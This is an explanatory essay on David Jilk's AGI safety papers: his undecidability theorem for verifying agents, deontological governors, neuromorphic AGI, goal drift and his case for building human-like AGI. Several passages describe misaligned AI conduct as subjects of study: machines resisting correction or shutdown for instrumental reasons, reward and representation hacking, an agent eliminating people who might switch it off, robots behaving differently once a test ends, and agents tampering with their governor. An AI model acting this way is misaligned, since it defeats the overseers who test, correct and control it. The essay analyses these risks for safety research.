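# David Jilk on neuromorphic AGI safety and conceptual-linguistic superintelligence

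## David Jilk and the debate he joined

David J. Jilk is a Colorado software entrepreneur who, between 2016 and 2022, wrote a handful of papers and essays on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that can handle the full range of tasks humans can. He wrote some alone and some with Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly, who study or simulate the human mind. Jilk argues that nobody can guarantee an AGI's good behaviour, that an AGI modelled on human cognition may be safer than a more alien design, and that a machine could not keep building ever more intelligent machines without something like human concepts and language. He told The Colorado Sun (2024) that his views on such questions were "not at all mainstream".

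### From software companies to brain models

Jilk earned a degree in computer science and engineering at MIT, then spent most of his career starting and running software companies. He founded one of the first, Feld Technologies, with Brad Feld, who later became an investor. According to his speaker profile for Drupal's 2011 conference in Chicago, he also co-founded Wideforce Systems, an early crowdsourcing firm, and ran Xaffire, an application performance management company that Quest Software later bought. By 2011 he was chief executive of another start-up, Standing Cloud.

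Jilk came to brain science by taking cognitive science classes at the University of Colorado Boulder. There he met O'Reilly, a professor whose laboratory builds computer simulations of the brain. By 2003 Jilk, O'Reilly and Daniel Cer had published a conference paper on how the connections between neurons change strength during learning. Jilk and O'Reilly founded eCortex in 2006 to sell applications of the laboratory's research, with Jilk as chief executive and O'Reilly as chief scientist.

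The first product was to be machine vision. Brad Feld (2006), in *eCortex*, described a neural network modelled on the human visual system. It learned 100 objects and then recognised them 96 per cent of the time, even when the researchers moved them within the image, shrank them to a tenth of their size or turned them slightly. Feld had invested in the company and admitted that he did not understand the science, so the figure is best read as the company's own. By 2009 the laboratory had reached 92.8 per cent accuracy on a harder test, in which the network had to recognise new objects from 100 familiar categories. Jilk and O'Reilly held that abstract thought grows out of concrete experience of seeing, reaching for and moving around things. Jilk's later account of concepts starts from the same conviction.

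*SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues, 2008) states that scientific starting point most fully. The name stands for "Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra", two cognitive architectures, or general computer models of how a mind works. ACT-R, whose developers work at Carnegie Mellon University, grew out of laboratory psychology. It stores knowledge in discrete chunks and acts by rules that fire when the current contents of memory match a pattern, while a numerical activation level governs how readily it retrieves each chunk. Leabra, O'Reilly's system, starts from simulated neurons and stores knowledge in the strengths of many connections between them. When the two teams began to collaborate in 2006, they found that they had reached much the same plan of the brain from these different starting points. In both architectures, for example, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select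 the next action.

For a demonstration, the teams took an ACT-R model that could navigate and replaced its visual module with a Leabra network that could recognise objects in raw images. They placed the combined agent in the video game Unreal Tournament and typed "find armor". The agent went through the rooms, identified each object it came to, and picked up the armour when it found it. Neither half could have done this alone, but the demonstration was modest because the researchers gave the agent the navigation points and object locations in symbolic form. They also linked the network's images to ACT-R's symbols themselves instead of letting the agent learn to do it. A 2007 model, which Jilk built with Herd and three others, went further. It reproduced the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession, and the subtler finding that looser mental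 control makes the blink smaller.

The philosophical part of the 2008 paper mostly defends pluralism, the view that no single level of description is the true one. Water is both molecules and waves, for example, and someone who knew only about the molecules would never think to look for the waves. Jilk and colleagues also conceded that neither architecture gave much detail on how the brain produces symbols, which they took to be what sets human thought apart from that of other animals. This concession matters more for what came later, because nine years later Jilk put the link between words and experience at the centre of his argument about runaway self-improvement.

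His formal tie to eCortex had loosened by then. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) describes himself as a minority shareholder in the company and an occasional consultant to it. The interest he disclosed is small, but it is relevant because he argues for building AGI on the human model.

### The grant and the papers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk, paid for the safety work. Jilk acknowledges grant 2015-144585, received through an affiliation with Theiss Research in La Jolla, California, but does not give the project's title. It was almost certainly "Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems". The institute's page of that title lists a recommended $98,400 and names Herd, then at the University of Colorado, as primary investigator. The page omits the grant number, but a progress note by Kumar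 (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Herd*, lists the first year's work under the heading "Risks of Brain-Style AI – Herd and Jilk".

"Neuromorphic" here means imitating the essential computations of human cognition, not using brain-like computer chips. Herd's project set out to run a neural network model of human decision-making in a highly simplified environment and watch for two kinds of change as the system learned: motivational drift, a change in the motivations its builders gave it, and representational drift, a change in its perceptions and concepts. Representational drift could alter what a motivation meant in practice even if the motivation itself stayed fixed. Kumar reports that Herd and Jilk spent the first year mostly discussing theory. They concluded that science understands the mammalian motivational system fairly well, that AGI builders might therefore copy it, and that most safety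 research was instead studying machines that maximise a single goal.

The proposal treated brain-style AI as a likely development with significant risks, to be studied before it arrived. By 2022 Jilk was urging people to build it on purpose. The publications in between, with the dates that he gives them, are these:

- 2016: *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, by Jilk alone; also a chapter in Roman Yampolskiy's 2019 collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*.
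- 2017: *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety*, with Herd, Read and O'Reilly, in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*.
- 2017: *An AGI Alignment Drive*, a working paper with Herd.
- 2017: *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, by Jilk alone, in the journal *Informatica*.
- 2019: *Goal Change in Intelligent Agents*, with Herd as first author, then Read, O'Reilly and Jilk, in the same Yampolskiy collection.
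- 2022: Jilk, in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, a short essay that he sent to a prize competition without, he wrote, aiming to win.

Jilk also wrote poetry during the same years. At the end of 2019 he began a science-fiction epic about the first human-level AGI, which he published in 2024.

### The debate of 2014 to 2017

The grant went to a field that had only recently begun to attract substantial funding. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round, and Herd's project received about one and a half per cent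 of that. Even the two best-known organisations in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, had annual budgets of only about $1 million each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

The central ideas were older. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and the machines it designed would be better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining series of AI systems, each of which builds a more intelligent one. The argument does not show how hard each step would be. If each gain in intelligence requires more effort than the last gain supplied, the series slows down or stops. Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic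 Superintelligence*, puts that question aside, assumes the outside conditions are favourable, and asks what the systems in the series would have to be like.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain that matters. Jilk uses the term less consistently. He first applies it to any system distinctly superior to humans in some domain, which includes a program that plays the board game Go. He then settles on any AI that can sustain an intelligence explosion, because a system able to stop people from interrupting the explosion could presumably stop them from interrupting anything else. Later in the same paper, he says that a superintelligence is more intelligent than humans by definition, but this does not follow from the ability to sustain an explosion. A system only as clever as a good engineering team might manage the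 first few steps, particularly if it could copy itself.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in a 2012 paper, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so no one can count on a machine being wise or kind because it is intelligent. In his well-known example, a machine could understand physics, economics and human psychology better than any person and use all of it to make as many paperclips as possible. On this view, intelligence is skill at finding the means to a goal, and that skill does not determine the goal. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It does not cover how likely a particular way of building and teaching a machine is to produce particular goals, and Jilk's case for human-like AGI depends on those likelihoods.

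Instrumental goals are goals that an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a few of them would help with nearly any final goal, and Bostrom developed the point in 2012. For example, a machine built to make paperclips and one built to cure diseases both have a reason to stay switched on, because neither can do its job when it is off. They have similar reasons to gather resources and become more intelligent. Each also has a reason to protect its final goal. If the paperclip-maker's goal changed, it would make fewer paperclips, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. Jilk accepts that preserving its purposes would matter to such a machine. The argument of his 2017 paper depends on how badly that aim conflicts with building a more intelligent successor.

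These ideas are much more alarming together than apart. The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good will, and the instrumental argument implies that even a machine with a harmless-looking goal has reasons to resist correction. An intelligence explosion might also leave very little time to correct it. The first system in the series would then have to be right from the start. Mathematical proof is attractive because testing seems a weak safeguard when one failure could leave no chance to try again.

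It is harder to say how far anyone expected a proof, because some of what Jilk criticized was only wording. In his 2016 paper, he collects what he calls "language of certainty" from the literature. Bostrom writes of ways to "guarantee" and "ensure" safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2008 of the "exact application of an exact art". Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark use "ensure" and "prove" in the list of research priorities that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. The institute also funded Jilk's paper. Jilk concedes in a footnote that Russell and his co-authors soften their wording when they discuss validation, the question of whether the rules set for a machine lead to the outcomes that people want.

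Some of it was a real research programme. One project in the 2015 round planned to build toy versions of agents that rewrite themselves only when they know the change is an improvement. Its summary on the Future of Life Institute's page describes the main obstacle. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that will act only on proofs that its actions are safe. To trust those proofs, the agent must first know that the logic it shares with the successor is consistent, because an inconsistent logic can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent and sufficiently strong system can prove its own consistency. The researchers had partial ways around this and wanted to build working versions.

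The institute that funded Jilk also funded sceptics at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA in the same round. They objected that proofs about self-improving machines rest on idealised assumptions about the world, and proposed systems that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supports. Jilk made a more general objection, with a theorem that no automatic procedure can check every possible agent against a set of rules for good behaviour. By 2022 he had the impression that researchers had given up on certainty for anything as complex as an AGI.

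Jilk's three arguments are connected. If safety cannot be proved, choosing between designs means comparing their risks, and Jilk thinks the comparison favours a human-like mind because people have long experience of raising human minds and predicting their behaviour. If an intelligence explosion requires human-like concepts, even a machine built on a different plan would need to think partly in human terms before it could start one.

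## Why good behaviour cannot be guaranteed

The theorem in Jilk's 2016 paper concerns verification, which means showing that an agent always follows a given set of rules. The theorem needs a repair and matters less in practice than it first appears to. Jilk also argues, without a theorem, that nobody can fully validate the rules (show that they lead to good outcomes) for an agent that acts in the physical world. This second argument is harder to answer.

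### Good histories and Good policies

Jilk adapts a standard model of an agent from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Time is divided into cycles, and in each cycle the agent must act before it receives that cycle's percept, which is the input from its sensors. A history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history.

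A deontology, written G, is the set of all histories that count as Good. Suppose a warehouse robot can drive or wait, and its camera reports in each cycle whether a person is in the aisle. One possible G contains every history in which the robot never drives immediately after the camera reports a person.

Jilk's theorem requires G to be non-trivial, meaning that some histories are Good and some are not. G must also be viable, meaning that the empty history, before anything has happened, is Good, and that for every Good history and every possible next percept, some action keeps the history Good. The warehouse rule meets both conditions because the robot can always wait.

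V is the set of policies that never step outside G. If x stands for the percepts so far and y for the actions so far, a policy P belongs to V when:

for every (x, y) in G and every percept x′, the history (xx′, yP(x, y)) is also in G.

Verifying an agent means showing that its policy belongs to V. This is slightly stricter than asking whether the agent will behave well, because it also covers Good histories that the agent would never produce. For example, a robot that always waits must still have a safe policy for histories in which it drove.

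### The proof and the gap in it

The proof relies on a theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The reason is Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the warehouse rule. They could take any program and build a robot that waits while it runs the program, then drives at people if the program finishes. The checker's result for the robot would show whether the program finishes. Since no algorithm can do that for every program, the perfect checker cannot exist.

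Jilk's proof has three steps:

1. Construct a policy that belongs to V. At every Good history, it picks an action that keeps the history Good.
2. Construct a policy outside V. Start from a history that is not Good and go back through it to a point where it was still Good. There must be one, because the empty history is Good. At that point, the policy takes the action that led out of G.
3. Some policies therefore belong to V and some do not, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which agents belong.

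Step 1 contains a mistake. Viability guarantees a Good action for each percept separately, but the agent acts before the percept arrives, so it needs a single action that is Good for all of them. Suppose the agent picks 0 or 1, then the environment picks 0 or 1, and G contains the histories in which each action equals the percept that follows it. This G is viable, since a matching action exists for either percept, and it is non-trivial. But no policy guarantees a correct guess every time, so V is empty. An algorithm that answers "no" for every agent is then always right, and the theorem as Jilk states it is false.

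To repair the proof, it is enough to require that after every Good history, some action is Good whatever percept follows. Viability guarantees such an action if the deontology is what Jilk calls consequence-independent, meaning that the final percept never affects whether a history is Good. But he does not make consequence-independence a condition of the theorem.

The proof also needs at least one policy in V that a computer can carry out, because Rice's theorem is about programs. Suppose the rule requires the agent's nth action to be 1 if the nth program on some list eventually finishes and 0 if it does not. A Good action exists at every step, but no program can always find it. No agent passes, so "no" is again always the right answer. This cannot happen if G is consequence-independent and an algorithm can recognise Good histories, because an agent can then check possible actions until it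 finds a Good one.

Under these two conditions, the theorem holds for ordinary rules about actions, including the warehouse rule. It covers a rule such as "never see an injured person" only if the robot always has some action that makes injury impossible.

Jilk calls the result "unsurprising" and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already mentioned the essence of it without proof. Jilk wanted to set out exactly what the limitation covers, but he left another question about its scope open. The question arises because Rice's theorem allows for programs that never respond, whereas a robot's controller has to respond in every cycle. If engineers already know that every program they check will respond, they can decide some properties easily. For example, they can check a rule about the first action alone by running the program for one cycle.

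Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, closed this gap with a separate theorem for robots that always respond within a fixed time. Their robot runs only a few steps of the background program in each cycle, so it always responds in time, and it changes its behaviour if the program finishes. The theorem's main condition is that bad behaviour still counts as bad after a period of idling. This excludes rules about the first action alone but covers rules such as obeying traffic law. They also proved that testing cannot determine for every robot whether it will behave well, because a robot that can detect the end of a test can behave differently afterwards.

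### Proofs about particular systems

These results do not rule out a proof about one particular program. Jilk makes this point himself with the example of an agent that never outputs any action, which can easily be shown to be harmless under the rules. Developers choose what they build, so they need only one program that is both useful and possible to verify, rather than a method that works for every program.

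Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that they will choose so carefully. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he observes that a leading machine-learning conference draws some 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, he calculates, there would be about a 91 per cent chance that the first AGI came from people who had not designed it for safety. He concludes that, in practice, developers will be dealing with an arbitrary program, as in Rice's theorem. Conference attendance is a weak basis for forecasting who will build AGI, and his conclusion would not follow even from a good forecast. A carelessly built system is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about it, though the proof may be very difficult.

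Yudkowsky pointed to microprocessors as evidence that engineers can verify complicated designs. Jilk objects on practical grounds that chip designers work from a stable specification because people have built chips before, whereas the developers of an AGI would keep changing both the design and its specification. They would need a new proof after every change to the code. If the system learns, the proof would also have to cover everything it might learn from every possible sequence of percepts.

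AI may weaken the objection about labour. If AI systems can write long proofs for a computer to check, redoing a proof after each change to a program could become routine. Some doubt would remain about the proof-checking software. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, points out that every verifier needs its own verifier, without end. But a simple checker that many people have examined leaves much less room for error than a long proof that only people have checked.

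Writing a proof requires an exact statement of what to prove. Developers of a large neural network have no such statement of what it does, so writing proofs faster does not help much. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the strongest safety cases for conventional systems, such as those for less than one failure in a billion demands, depend on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, because training shapes a system's behaviour by experiment and leaves its inner workings hard to understand.

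Developers could instead limit the system enough that a computer can check every case. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from neural networks that perform a fixed amount of calculation and therefore always finish. If the input is L bits long, the question is decidable in principle, because a program could try all 2^L possible inputs and compare each output with the rules. But 100 bits already give about 1.3 × 10^30 inputs, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

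Limits on running time and on input are both necessary. Jilk's agents base each action on their whole history, so the number of cases keeps multiplying with every cycle unless the agent's working life is also limited. Melo and colleagues discuss a similar problem with language models. Developers can limit the length of a single answer, but an agent program that calls the model repeatedly in a loop may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a hard limit on the number of steps, among other ways to force a halt, and admit that making alignment decidable does not by itself achieve it.

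### Checking each action as it comes

Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any that break the rules with a harmless one, so that no one has to check the whole system in advance. Jilk had described much the same method nine years earlier. He called it a "deontological governor", a name partly based on the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots.

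Jilk's governor sits between the agent and its motors. It receives the history so far and the agent's proposed action. If the action keeps the history in G, the governor lets it through; otherwise it substitutes one that does. As long as an algorithm can recognise Good histories, engineers should be able to build such a governor and prove by hand that it works. They would not need to redo the proof when the agent learns or its developers rewrite it. Jilk claims that a Good substitute always exists if G is viable, but in the guessing game the governor has no safe action to substitute. This is the same mistake as in his theorem, and the same repair fixes it.

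Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write that their results rule out ethical governors in general, but the results do not apply to Jilk's design. The claim goes back to *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), which considered a module that must work out from a robot's program whether the robot's action will be ethical. A robot could run the same module, see the prediction and do the opposite. Jilk's governor does not have to predict the action, because the agent has already given it the proposed action.

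The governor's weaknesses are more practical. A new sensor or motor requires a new version of G, and G must forbid the agent from tampering with the governor. The governor also depends on its sensor data. If the warehouse camera misses a person, the governor will let the robot drive without breaking any of its rules. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround AI with several layers of simpler guards of this kind, but they face the same problem. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning. Melo and colleagues compare their filter with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained filters that block potentially harmful outputs from language models. These put the idea into practice, but they come without a guarantee because they learn what to block from examples.

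An agent that can build other agents poses a harder problem. Writing a successor's code is an action, so G has to classify it as Good or Bad. If it is Good only when the successor will always stay within G, then recognising Good histories requires verifying arbitrary programs. No algorithm can do that, so a governor for such a G is impossible to build. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to carry the same governor, but then each successor must have the same inputs and outputs as the original, with the same meanings. He also doubts that an algorithm could always determine whether an agent had installed the governor properly.

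Another solution would be to allow only successors that come with a proof of safety, since checking a finished proof is mechanical. This would make the rule decidable, but it would also forbid every safe successor for which nobody had found a proof. Jilk expects any solution to have this kind of drawback. He accepts that developers can make the rules computable, but objects that this may prevent a general intelligence from doing much of what it ought to be able to do.

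### From actions to outcomes

The difficulties so far concern whether an agent follows its rules, but Jilk thinks the largest one is choosing rules that guarantee good outcomes. To do that, someone would have to work out which combinations of motor movements, in which patterns of light and sound, lead to harm. Physics cannot provide the answer, because its models are incomplete and, in chaotic systems, a small measurement error soon ruins a forecast. An AGI would also deal with people, and psychology and sociology predict much less well than physics does. Nor do correct parts guarantee good results. Jilk gives the example of a microprocessor. Engineers can verify its design thoroughly, but this does not ensure that people will use it to build only good AI.

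Jilk is too quick to conclude from imperfect prediction that validation is futile. Engineers can make a bridge safe without predicting its every vibration, by calculating the worst load it will have to carry and building it to hold more. Similarly, a robot whose motors are too weak to break a bone is safe in that respect whatever its software does. This approach works for limited machines and specific harms, but it is much less promising for a general intelligence that can talk to people, because nobody knows how to calculate the worst effect of a conversation. Jilk responds to proposals for limiting the agent by arguing that no clear line separates limits that guarantee good outcomes from those that don't, and that a sufficiently limited agent may no longer be a general intelligence.

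Some researchers had tried to make the problem easier by verifying only the part of a system that makes decisions. Jilk uses an extreme example to show how this can fail. An AI has an inner component with two possible outputs, "choose a Good action" and "choose a Bad action". Its developers program the component to always output the first, and can prove that it does. The agent's intentions are then provably good, but the rest of the system still determines what the agent does.

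Jilk was criticising a 2013 design by Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster, in which a component that reasons in logical symbols makes the decisions while other software handles perception and movement. He accepts that this can be useful for a machine in a narrow and regulated setting, but objects that for an AGI the proof covers only the symbols, not what they refer to. Suppose the component contains the rule "never kill a human" and the system can recognise humans without error. It still needs a definition of killing. Its developers could list methods such as weapons and poisons, but the list would never be complete, and a system that gained from someone's death could find a method that was not on it. If they wrote "do not cause a human's death" instead, they would need to define "cause", and people disagree about how far that word covers negligence, shared responsibility and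 small risks.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) partly addressed outcomes. They worked on a governor that forecasts the likely results of each option and then uses ethical rules to choose one, and they extended a method for verifying agents to cover it. But even if a governor is proved to use its forecasts correctly, the forecasts may still be wrong.

Some researchers had not given up on certainty, contrary to Jilk's impression in 2022. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published the following year by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Stuart Russell, proposes combining a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. This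 is a better proposal than the ones Jilk criticised, because the proof must cover the AI's effects on the world. A cautious model could also give ranges or probabilities where exact prediction is impossible. But the guarantee is only as good as the model, and if the model omits a way for the AI to cause harm, the proof will too. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative".

Writing proofs faster does not make the specification easier to write. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on how to validate AI agents that plan and use tools over many steps. They observe that conventional testing assumes explicit requirements, while people give agents goals such as "use tools safely" or "escalate appropriately", whose meaning depends on the situation and on what happens later. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour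 stays acceptable over time. Like "never kill a human", "use tools safely" is hard to define, and developers are already deploying agents with instructions of this kind.

### Who has used the paper

Yampolskiy, the paper's most visible reader, cited its criticism of "language of certainty" in the year it appeared, included the paper in his collection, and quoted its conclusion in *On Controllability of AI* in arguing that people will not be able to control advanced AI. Jilk's own conclusion is milder. He thinks careful design can improve the odds, and he objects to judging designs by a standard of perfect safety that none can meet.

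Few others seem to have built on Jilk's result. In *Book Review AI Safety and Security*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a reviewer of the whole collection found the mathematical symbols unnecessary and the chapter "too technical for a non-expert audience". Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann covered some of the same ground in their two papers without citing Jilk, as did Melo and colleagues. Jilk himself used the result to support his 2017 argument that a machine could not be sure its successor would keep its goals, and his case for choosing a human-like AGI on the grounds of comparative risk.

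## Building AGI on the human model

Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly made the case for a human-like AGI in their 2017 paper on neuromorphic AGI safety. Critics mostly doubt that anyone could copy the right parts of a human mind, and one of the co-authors now agrees with them.

### When human analogies hold

Anthropomorphic reasoning, or predicting how a system will behave by analogy with human psychology, has a bad reputation in AI safety. A person who made paperclips all day would get bored, but a machine would get bored only if it had some mechanism that produces boredom. Jilk and his co-authors think neuromorphic AGI is an exception because its builders would copy its mechanisms from people. If they copied whatever causes boredom, they would have good reason to expect the AGI to get bored, though the reliability of that prediction would depend on how accurate the copy was.

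"Neuromorphic" covers a wide range of systems. A neuromorphic system need not reproduce every neuron, as whole brain emulation would by scanning a particular brain and running it as software. At the other extreme, Jilk and his co-authors note that Google DeepMind works mainly with "neuromorphic deep learning methods". By that usage, a program that learns to play Atari games would be neuromorphic, though nobody would use child psychology to predict its behavior. The argument from human analogy needs a narrower sense, in which builders copy human motivation as well as human learning. Jilk explicitly called for this in 2022, proposing AGI that is neuromorphic "throughout" and not only in its perception.

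According to Jilk, Bostrom suggests several times in *Superintelligence* that the neuromorphic route may be the most dangerous. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* gives the usual reasons. An emulation would reproduce a person's values along with everything else, and an AI designed from scratch might be clean enough for its builders to prove things about it. But the builders of a partial copy of the brain might get it to work without understanding it, and might leave out whatever makes people decent.

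According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Jilk and his co-authors reply that proofs will probably be hard to find for any type of AGI, and that builders of a neuromorphic system could at least use people's extensive knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan its training. This is a fair answer about AI designed from scratch, but it does not address the comparison with emulation, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would keep safeguards that a partial copy might lose. The review also describes a compromise. Human values depend largely on brain circuits that all mammals share, so developers could give a learning system the values that come from these circuits and let it infer the rest from human behaviour, without copying the brain.

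### Drives that come before concepts

The main proposal in the 2017 paper concerns basic drives, built-in motivations that exist before an agent has concepts and shape how it learns them. Jilk and his co-authors suggest that drives towards social interaction may be essential to cognitive development and could also make an AGI friendlier to people.

A child's social drive could support two kinds of learning. Newborns prefer to look at faces, and a child who enjoys company spends a lot of time watching and listening to people. The child learns words and concepts this way, and also what pleases and hurts other people. If AGI develops similarly, builders who left out the social drives to save effort would get a less capable system. Including those drives would then improve both safety and ability, which is unusual and would be welcome.

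According to a summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety* also questions the orthogonality thesis on these grounds. If drives shape how a mind learns to think, builders cannot choose its goals and its intelligence separately. One such design would not refute the thesis as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, but the design's builders would have less freedom.

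How much freedom they would have is disputed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera who studies the algorithms of the brain, thinks they would have plenty. In his view, a brain-like AGI has a learning system and a separate reward function, the code that determines what the system finds rewarding. Programmers can write whatever they like in that code, such as a drive to predict stock prices. In *Two subsystems*, he calls brain-like AGI with dangerous, radically non-human motivations the default outcome unless people work to prevent it.

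Language models are some evidence for Byrnes's view on this point. They have acquired language and a great deal of human knowledge without a built-in drive for company. They may have benefited indirectly from the social drives of the people who wrote their training text, but a system evidently doesn't need such drives itself to learn this much.

According to the Hugging Face summary, the paper also proposes rewards that satiate, as food does when people are full. A limit on each reward would remove the incentive to pursue one thing without end, as a paperclip maximiser does. But an AGI would still have an incentive to secure future rewards, much as someone who has just eaten may still fill the larder. It could go to great lengths to secure even a modest supply of something.

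In the paper, Jilk and his co-authors propose working out human social instincts and installing them in an AGI before raising it among people. Byrnes distinguishes this proposal from the common suggestion that developers should simply raise an AGI in a loving family in *Two paths forward*, a post he revised in January 2026. He points out that people have tried that with wolves and chimpanzees, and that some of those people have lost limbs. He finds the paper "generally quite reasonable" and thinks a loving family would probably work once those instincts are in place.

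But he doubts it would be practical. If a brain-like AGI ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, it could gain the equivalent of 20 years' experience in a week. Thousands of hours of conversation at human speed would take up most of its training time, and teams that skipped the conversations would get ahead. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might learn mostly by watching videos, which developers can speed up. He also warns that childhood may have limited influence, because a system that keeps learning will go on adapting to the world afterward.

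### How goals change

An AGI with suitable drives and a good childhood could still end up with different goals. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, describe four ways this could happen, including the two kinds of drift that Herd's project set out to study:

- **Motivation drift** is a change in what the agent wants. People learn to like mushrooms, and they come to want money for its own sake because it has brought them other things.
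- **Representation drift** is a change in how the agent understands the world. Someone who comes to think of cows as pets may start protecting cows.
- **Motivation hacking** occurs when an agent deliberately edits its own motivations to make them easier to satisfy.
- **Representation hacking** occurs when an agent deliberately alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate some instead of looking after real ones.

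Preventing motivation drift can make representation drift worse. Suppose developers hard-code the goal "make people happy" and prevent the agent from pursuing anything else for its own sake. The agent starts by pleasing people in ordinary ways. As it learns more, it concludes that forcing heroin on them would produce more happiness. The goal's wording has not changed, and the agent has no other values that would count against the plan.

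People have some protection against this because their values spread. Herd and colleagues take from earlier work the example of a Christian who loses their faith but keeps helping the poor. Helping the poor began as a way to follow God's word but became worthwhile in itself, so it survived the loss of faith. But the same process causes motivation drift, so developers who block it to keep the goals stable also remove the protection.

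Reward hacking introduces another trade-off. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that keeps its owner in ecstasy, with pauses long enough to eat and stay healthy. People who judge the offer by their present goals will refuse, because they would stop pursuing those goals, while people who add up future rewards will accept. An AGI of the second kind might rewrite its reward system. It would still have a reason to get rid of people, because it would want to keep running and they might switch it off.

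Developers could make the agent predict the results of each action and judge them by its current goals. This takes a lot of computing power, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions, relying for the rest on a quick learned sense of what has worked before. Herd and colleagues suggest a hybrid, in which the agent uses the quick method to choose what to think about and the slower predictive method to choose what to do. Even the hybrid would not stop representation hacking unless the developers also defined the goals so that no simulation could satisfy them.

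Herd and colleagues conclude that a human-like system greatly reduces representation drift but risks motivation drift and both kinds of hacking, while fixed goals reduce those risks but make representation drift more likely. They lean towards the human-like system, partly because developers may be able to build it sooner. They also argue that most people, given nearly unlimited power, would probably make others much better off and prevent disasters such as nuclear war. This is a large assumption, since nobody has ever had that much power and the record of the rulers who came closest is not encouraging.

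### The case for building it soon

In his 2022 essay for the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation offering prizes for arguments about AI risk, Jilk recommended building a human-like AGI deliberately and without much delay. He called this a "devil you know" strategy. Nobody fully understands how children develop morally, but people have raised them for millennia and psychologists have studied them for a century. People have no comparable experience with an alien kind of mind.

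Jilk also sees an advantage in the messiness of human values. He writes that we call people sociopaths when they pursue a single goal without mercy, so we should not build an AGI that resembles one. A human-like AGI would have many motives, which would change over time and which nobody could fully put into words. This would make it less like a paperclip maximiser but also harder to predict, even though predictability was supposed to be the advantage of a familiar mind. Jilk accepts that its builders could not know its eventual goals, just as parents cannot know what their children will want as adults.

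His reason for haste is that AGI is only one of several threats. He cites an estimate by Martin Hellman that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of at least one such war is:

1 − 0.99^78 ≈ 0.54, or about 54 per cent.

Jilk compares this with the 9 per cent chance of an AGI catastrophe by 2100 that he derives from the Future Fund's estimates. Engineered diseases and other dangers add to the total. He expects governments to reduce these risks but never to make them negligible, so he describes the future as a race in which well-aligned AGI must arrive before one of the disasters.

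The arithmetic is right, but 54 per cent is too high for the purpose. It assumes that the yearly risk never falls, and it covers any nuclear war, including one that most of humanity survives. Jilk writes as though such a war would end humanity. He also admits that working out how to build a human-like AGI with a reasonable chance of alignment will take time, and a team that feels it is losing a race is likely to spend less time on it. Hurrying helps only if it adds less risk than an earlier AGI would remove, and Jilk does not estimate either amount.

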